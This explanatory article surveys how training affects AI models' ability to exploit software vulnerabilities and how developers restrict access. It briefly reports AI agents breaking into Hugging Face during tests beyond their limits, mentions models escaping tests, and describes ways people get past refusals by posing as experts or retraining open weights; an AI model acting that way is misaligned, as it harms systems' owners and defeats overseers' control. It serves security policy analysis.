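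The word "clearly" matters in that policy because finding flaws and probing a simulated system for weaknesses are also useful to attackers. The training appears to have improved both offensive and defensive skills. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench within ten tries, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Some of that improvement would probably have come from general progress anyway. The model's repair skills lagged behind. When Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to patch CyberGym's vulnerabilities, another run of the same model judged only 15% of the patches equivalent to the human ones, although some of the others may have been valid repairs of a different kind.

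The policy may still have held back exploitation skill for a while. Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was good at finding flaws but almost never succeeded at writing exploits unaided. This gap could exist because Anthropic trained for the first skill and avoided the second, or because exploitation is simply harder. Anthropic doesn't state whether the 2025 policy applied to Opus 4.6, so the model's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

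If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is accurate, the policy didn't last long as a barrier. Outsiders have to take that account largely on trust because they cannot inspect the training data.

Avoiding the reward probably works better for small, specialised models. VulnLLM-R, for example, learned to detect vulnerabilities without having to break a program. Its findings could still help an attacker choose where to look, but it is far from having the general ability to plan and test that Anthropic credits for Mythos Preview's exploits. Avoiding the reward works least well for large general-purpose models, which are the ones most people use.

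### Why Kimi K3 fell short

Kimi K3 seemed to be nearly as good as its rivals at programming but not at exploits, which suggests that skill at exploitation does not always follow from general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that its training data may explain the difference. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers could pick up its programming skills but miss its skill at exploitation.

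If this were right, it would be good evidence that training choices matter, because a student model would have gained one ability and not the other. But it rests on an accusation, and an ordinary lag behind closed models is a simpler explanation that fits Kimi K3's zero just as well. The Decoder reports that AISI had estimated open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, so that lag would put it level with the best closed models of mid-December to mid-March. Those models couldn't take control on ExploitBench either. Mythos Preview, the first that reliably could, was only three months old when Kimi K3 came out.

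AISI warned against using its estimate to predict when open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because its data predates both models. The lag and the alleged distillation could both have contributed. But the zero comes from one difficult target. On Moonshot's own test, which also requires a model to run its own code on the target, Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks.

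### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model provides the most direct published evidence on whether a developer can remove the skill through training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training before releasing it. For comparison, the company also tested a version trained with that material.

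Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its later training grew. The company traced the improvement to security-related content in the general data used for mid-training, the stage between initial training on text and final adjustment, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

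The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
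| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds may also hide part of the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. The two scores would then correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%, a gap of nearly 12 points. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate.

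But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. The unrestricted version scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and 47.7 of those points, or 83%, remained after the removal. The removal's effect was about twice the difference between the unrestricted version and DeepSeek's rival model, which is noticeable but hardly puts K3.1 Pro in a different class.

General improvement is one likely reason so much of the skill survived. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas. That would make it more persistent and better at programming even without any security tasks. Anthropic proposes the same mechanism for Mythos Preview, but here a developer has at least published a comparison.

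The filter may also have missed useful material. Ordinary programming data contains many bugs and their fixes, and a model learns something about memory errors from a fix for one, even if nobody labels it as security. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also built on a model that could already write some exploits, and leaving material out of later training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned earlier. The 81% therefore does not cleanly measure how much attack skill comes from general training alone.

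Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the skill came along with broad coding data. That description is generous, since reinforcement learning included security tasks. The case still shows how a reward can build a skill the developer did not intend, so a developer's statement that it did not explicitly train for exploitation does not rule out that training produced the skill.

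Moonshot ran the test itself, on its own benchmark. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is probably more reliable than the ranking against other companies' models, because Moonshot could hold more conditions constant.

### What these comparisons can't separate

None of these results isolates the effect of rewarding confirmed flaws. Moonshot removed written material and reinforcement learning tasks together, so the reward could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the 9.5-point drop. The figures also don't show how much of the removed reward was for triggering flaws and how much was for exploiting them.

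Comparisons between generations of models are even harder to interpret. Mythos Preview differs from Opus 4.6 in its training as a whole, and GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in ways that OpenAI hasn't fully described. Epoch AI's index can show a jump in exploitation skill, but not which type of training caused it. In comparisons between countries, the testing conditions differ too. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models, and the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the tests they could run on it.

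The test results that would matter most to a defender are also missing, as they are for Xiaomi's small experiment. Moonshot's published comparison measures exploitation, but not whether the released version also became worse at finding flaws for maintainers or patching them. Without those results, nobody can tell whether the removal took away attack skill in particular or made the model somewhat worse at all security work.

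Developers can best fill these gaps because they know what went into their models. Maier suggests asking other companies to report the kind of comparison Moonshot published. So far, most of the public evidence on how removing security training affects a leading model comes from one company's test of one model.

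## Who gets the capability, and how it is misused

Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's exploitation tasks even after the company removed security material from the model's training. If developers can't reliably keep attack skill out of a strong model, they have to protect the public largely by controlling who uses it and for what. The table lists five ways a trained capability reaches people, from the most controlled to the least.

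| Route | Who can use it | Main restraint | How the restraint can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Staff and the company's own agents | Access controls and isolated tests | A model breaks out of a test, or someone steals its parameters |
| Vetted access | Approved people and organisations | Identity checks, terms of use and monitoring | Someone steals or misuses an approved account |
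| Public access | Anyone with an account | Refusals, monitoring and bans | Users disguise their requests or open new accounts |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Choices the developer makes before release | Users retrain the model to stop refusing |
| Published training tasks | Anyone able to train a model | The cost and skill that training requires | Training becomes cheap and easy |

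### Models that a developer holds back

A company has the most control over a model it hasn't released. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The next month, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers full access to Astra's security capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

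A delay gives the developer time to build safeguards and others time to repair their software, but the model can still do harm in the meantime. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during the company's own tests, without any outside user asking them to.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview before attackers had models with similar skills. About 50 partners used it to scan their own code. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations, which must each meet the company's security requirements.

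By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them high or critical. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Some severity ratings may be too high, since open-source maintainers often rated Claude's findings lower than Claude did. In September, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings across 113 open-source projects, an average of fewer than two per project.

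Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If he is right, restricting Mythos does little to stop attackers from finding flaws. Epoch AI's analysis is partly consistent with this view, because it showed a clear jump in exploitation but didn't establish how much discovery had improved on a fixed budget. The restriction therefore probably limits exploitation more than discovery. But it also prevents most maintainers from running the model themselves, so they have to wait for Anthropic or a partner to scan their code.

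### OpenAI's programme for vetted users

In April 2026, OpenAI began to rely less on restricting what its models can do and more on checking who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for verified users. It offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests.

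The wider programme, now called Daybreak, combines models for approved users with Codex Security. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, it covers the whole defensive process, from listing an organisation's systems to proving that a repair worked. In August, OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of access, Blue and Red. Both levels are for defensive work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The names presumably come from security work, where a blue team defends a system and a red team tests it by simulating an attack.

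OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in the programme, on 5 November. *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained the model to find flaws an attacker could use and confirm they are real, while staying within the limits a researcher sets. A year earlier, Anthropic had said it avoided training that clearly favoured attackers. OpenAI now openly trains for a skill close to the attacker's, and relies on vetting, monitoring and the model staying within its limits to restrict that skill to defenders. The last safeguard matters because the agents in the Hugging Face case went far outside their limits.

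OpenAI still prohibits approved Trusted Access users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. The ban on unauthorised tests is hard to enforce from inside a conversation, because a request to get a staff badge out of the badge program looks the same whether it comes from a tester the organisers hired or from a thief. Checking the user's identity gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't establish that the user has permission to attack a particular system.

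Since June, approved security companies have also been able to build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This helps organisations without their own security experts. It also means OpenAI depends partly on the security companies to notice misuse.

OpenAI announced the programme's largest subsidy, a $1 billion commitment, in September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The money pays for access to models, training, technical support and partnerships for those who protect essential services. An earlier grant scheme for security teams offered $10 million in credits.

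### A specialised model inside one product

Microsoft took a narrower approach with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model released in July 2026 for finding, checking, ranking and patching vulnerabilities. According to the *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026), the model has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run. Customers can use it only inside MDASH, Microsoft's code-scanning system, and Microsoft has to approve each customer. ITPro's *Microsoft unveils cut-price AI for security with latest in-house model launch* reported plans for a public preview from 3 August, but the model card describes a private one.

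Microsoft developed the model in environments where it could run real software, and trained it to perform defensive tasks such as patching bugs and not to perform offensive ones such as deploying malware. The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, the benchmark that requires working exploits. That looks like evidence that a developer can train a model to be useful for defense without making it capable of attacks.

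The other results weaken that conclusion. The model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether an agent can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, so it has some exploitation skill. Microsoft tested the release version, after safety training, so the zeros could mean either that the model was unable to write the exploits or that it refused to try. Microsoft also used simple agent software for these tests and says that scores may be higher when the model works with other models in MDASH.

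A second set of scores shows again how much depends on the checker. In Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, Microsoft gives three results for MDASH on CyberGym:

| What counts as a success | MDASH score |
|---|---|
| Any crash, including one from a different flaw | 96% |
| At least one of several inputs triggers a known flaw in the benchmark | 90.4% |
| The single input the system finally chooses triggers a known flaw | 86.3% |

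Microsoft's chart compares the highest figure with scores of 83.2% to 85.6% for four rivals. If the rivals' scores use the strictest measure, Microsoft's lead over the best of them shrinks from about ten points to less than one. Microsoft's scores are also for the whole system, which passes the hardest tenth of its tasks to GPT-5.4.

Before release, Microsoft's testers used more than a million automated conversations to try to get past the model's safeguards, and an outside assessor reported no critical problems. Microsoft also made the model cautious about ambiguous requests, and accepts that it will sometimes refuse legitimate defenders. The model is also restricted to one product, MDASH, which limits misuse further by running code in isolated environments without internet access.

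Suleyman and Gallot call cybersecurity "a live reinforcement learning loop". Microsoft can see which flaws proved exploitable and which attacks its defences stopped across 1.6 million customers, and it wants to use these outcomes to keep improving its models. Future defensive models might learn from real attacks as well as practice targets. Rewarding a model for containing an attack would also match a defender's aim more closely than rewarding it for causing a crash.

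### Public access

A model that anyone can use through an account still runs on the developer's computers. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also change these safeguards after release, or withdraw the model.

These measures also hinder defenders. Axios reports that many have met high refusal rates across the leading models, which is one reason OpenAI offers a more permissive version to approved users. Meanwhile, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who posed as security experts when asking Gemini for help. Others bought anonymous access to leading models or created new accounts automatically, so a ban might only delay them.

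Google found criminals stealing access to paid AI services and reselling it, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). Others broke into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems there. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total. Such theft could also undermine vetted access, because someone who steals an approved user's account can use whatever that user was approved to use.

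### Open weights

None of these controls works after a developer releases a model's parameters. Each person who downloads them has a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its own copy or publish a safer version, but it can't delete the downloaded copies. It also doesn't see the requests people make to those copies, so it can't detect abuse or ban anyone.

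Refusals are no more secure, because the tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as the rest of what the model has learned. Someone with a copy of the model can train it further until it complies. Before deciding to release gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed attackers could do this and trained the model as a skilled attacker might. A licence can forbid such retraining, but criminals are unlikely to obey it.

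The developer's most important choices therefore come before release. It can test the most dangerous version of the model that others might create, decline to publish the model, or leave some material out of the training data. Leaving material out made only a modest difference to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open models have benefits that vetted programmes can't match. A volunteer maintainer can use one without applying for access, and an organisation can examine confidential code without sending it to an outside company.

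The gap between closed and open models also limits how long restricted access can protect the public. AISI estimates this gap at four to seven months, though that may not hold for Mythos Preview. Nearly seven months after that model's announcement, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. A head start of that length mostly helps organisations that repair their software quickly.

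### Published training tasks

A developer can also publish the means of teaching the skill. Xiaomi released training environments along with MiMo-V2.6, including the security tasks from its small experiment on triggering known flaws. Anyone with enough computing power can now use them to train a different model.

The danger is limited because the tasks cover known flaws and reward a model for triggering them, not for taking control of a system. A capable attacker could assemble similar material from public records, so the release mainly saves them work. It also lets independent researchers test what models learn from the reward, including whether practice at triggering flaws makes a model better at exploiting or repairing them.

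Cost offers little protection in the long run. The final model in the Linux study cost an estimated $121 to train, although the study's tasks were simpler than Xiaomi's. As with open weights, Xiaomi can't take its tasks back if someone later shows that they teach more attack skill than it expected.

### What attackers have done

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, though an attacker also needed a valid login. The criminals planned to use it against many targets. Google worked with the tool's developer to disrupt the operation and may have prevented the exploit from being used.

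The evidence that AI was involved is indirect. Google had "high confidence" because the code resembled a model's output and contained an invented severity score. Google did not identify the model, but did not believe it was Gemini. The flaw was a logic error, which sanitizers and fuzzers usually miss. Rewarding a model for crashes would not directly teach it to find one, so this case suggests that general skill at reading code can be dangerous too.

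Two articles, both titled *Google*, report findings from Google Threat Intelligence Group's September study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026) reports that monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Kovacs (2026) adds that vulnerabilities found with AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely.

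Google attributed the rise in exploitation to attackers who quickly exploit flaws that others have already disclosed or patched, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. It said AI may make this easier than finding new flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups had started by the end of the first week.

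Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek to search for targets, gather attack tools and start attacks without human intervention. The campaign used seven vulnerabilities, but the break-ins that Unit 42 could confirm came from manual exploitation, so the case is better evidence of automated searching than of automated break-ins.

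*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google researchers found a system in November that they named exploit_agent. It compared software before and after a patch, worked out which flaw the patch removed, then wrote and ran an attack on computers that lacked the update. Google believes this is the first case of attackers automating the whole process, from studying a vulnerability to breaking in. The server that held exploit_agent also held data stolen from victims, and the targets appeared to include French media, entertainment and education websites.

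The system used both leading commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines. A company that detects the abuse can close the attackers' account, but it can't shut off a model they run themselves.

The finding has limits, because Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had breached, and Matthews reports that some AI-written exploits failed and that the tools often left traces security teams could recognise. After the developers of PHP, a widely used web programming language, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them, which would make them similar to the invented reports that once troubled the curl project.

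John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". That may be changing. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month of data is too little to establish a trend, and the count includes zero-days that people found without AI.

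These cases show that attackers use language models, sometimes with little supervision. They don't show whether rewarding models for confirmed exploitation during training contributed to the attacks, because Google and Unit 42 studied the attackers' tools and not how the models in them were trained.

### What the 1% figure can show

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 look more reassuring. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities in the period. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing.

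With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The figure is still good evidence against the fear that attackers would exploit AI-found flaws unusually often once those flaws became public. Garrity, who compiled the data, concludes that leading models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

The data can't fully support the second half of that conclusion because they record whether AI helped find a vulnerability, not whether it helped exploit one. If exploit_agent attacked a flaw that a person had found, the attack would not add to the 14. Garrity used his own record of Glasswing findings and a collection from the University of California, Berkeley. These data also depend on someone crediting AI with the discovery, and criminals who find a zero-day with AI have no reason to announce it.

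For vulnerabilities known to be exploited, VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between publication and evidence of exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. A flaw published in mid-June had only two weeks to appear in the figures, so the final exploitation rate for these vulnerabilities will probably be higher. The data also end before the peak in disclosures that Google recorded in July and August.

Even at a steady exploitation rate, the number of exploited vulnerabilities also grows as more are published. At 1.3%, 5,000 new vulnerabilities a month would lead to 65 exploited ones, and 10,000 would lead to 130. But VulnCheck found that the number exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at roughly 200 in the half-year, even as publications rose. This suggests that attackers had not kept pace with discovery by June, but it is unclear from Google's later figures whether they have begun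 to catch up.

### What governments have done

Governments have mostly worked with developers as testers and users. OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. The US government took part in discussions before Anthropic expanded Glasswing, and was among the first testers with full access to Astra. These arrangements let officials learn what a model can do before attackers have it, but access alone doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

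Legal pressure is growing too. CyberScoop, which published Otto's article, also reports that California has sued OpenAI over hacking by its agents during the summer. A lawsuit can punish a company after the harm and may make others more careful, but it can't recall an open-weight model and has little effect on an attacker in another country.

### Who gains in the end

Anthropic expects language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a dangerous transition. Carlini and colleagues compare the models with fuzzers, which also worried people when they first came into wide use. Attackers did use fuzzers to find flaws, but the tools became a standard part of defence, and services such as OSS-Fuzz now run them continuously on important open-source projects.

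The argument is strongest for developers who can search their code before releasing it. They have the source code, can repair what they find, and need to remove each flaw only once to protect everyone who installs the new version. Later attackers then have fewer flaws to find. Firefox is the best example so far. According to HotHardware, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to patch more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in one version as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of an earlier version. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) makes a similar forecast for Google, that code will become harder to exploit than ever after a "critical window of risk".

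The comparison with fuzzers is limited, however, because the best models give attackers far more help. A fuzzer only finds inputs that crash a program, whereas these models can also write the exploit and carry the attack through a network.

The opposing argument starts from the old imbalance that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Suleyman and Gallot, who are selling a defensive product, describe attackers as searching for "just a single weakness". Suppose a company has to install an urgent patch on 200 machines, each with a 99% chance of getting it in time. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one machine stays exposed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even at 99.9% per machine, it is about 18%.

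Getting better at finding flaws can make this problem worse for a while. An attacker can tell from any patch roughly where the old version was weak, and exploit_agent turned that information into attacks automatically. When defenders fix more flaws, they also publish more of these clues, which stay useful until everyone has installed the updates. On this view, a model like Mythos Preview can help attackers even if they never use it.

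A vulnerable machine isn't always successfully attacked, because an attacker may be unable to reach it or may set off an alarm. Automatic updates also shorten the time that machines stay vulnerable. But these protections are weakest in organisations with old equipment and few staff, so the benefits of AI are likely to be uneven. A browser company can find a flaw, fix it and update most of its users within days, while a hospital usually has to wait for its suppliers to issue patches and then find a safe time to install them.

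The evidence up to November fits the risky transition Anthropic describes better than it fits a lasting advantage for either side. Defenders have found many flaws, while attackers have become faster at exploiting unpatched ones. The length of the transition will depend more on how quickly people install patches than on how well the next model finds flaws. The technical support in OpenAI's $1 billion commitment could therefore matter more to a hospital than the model access.
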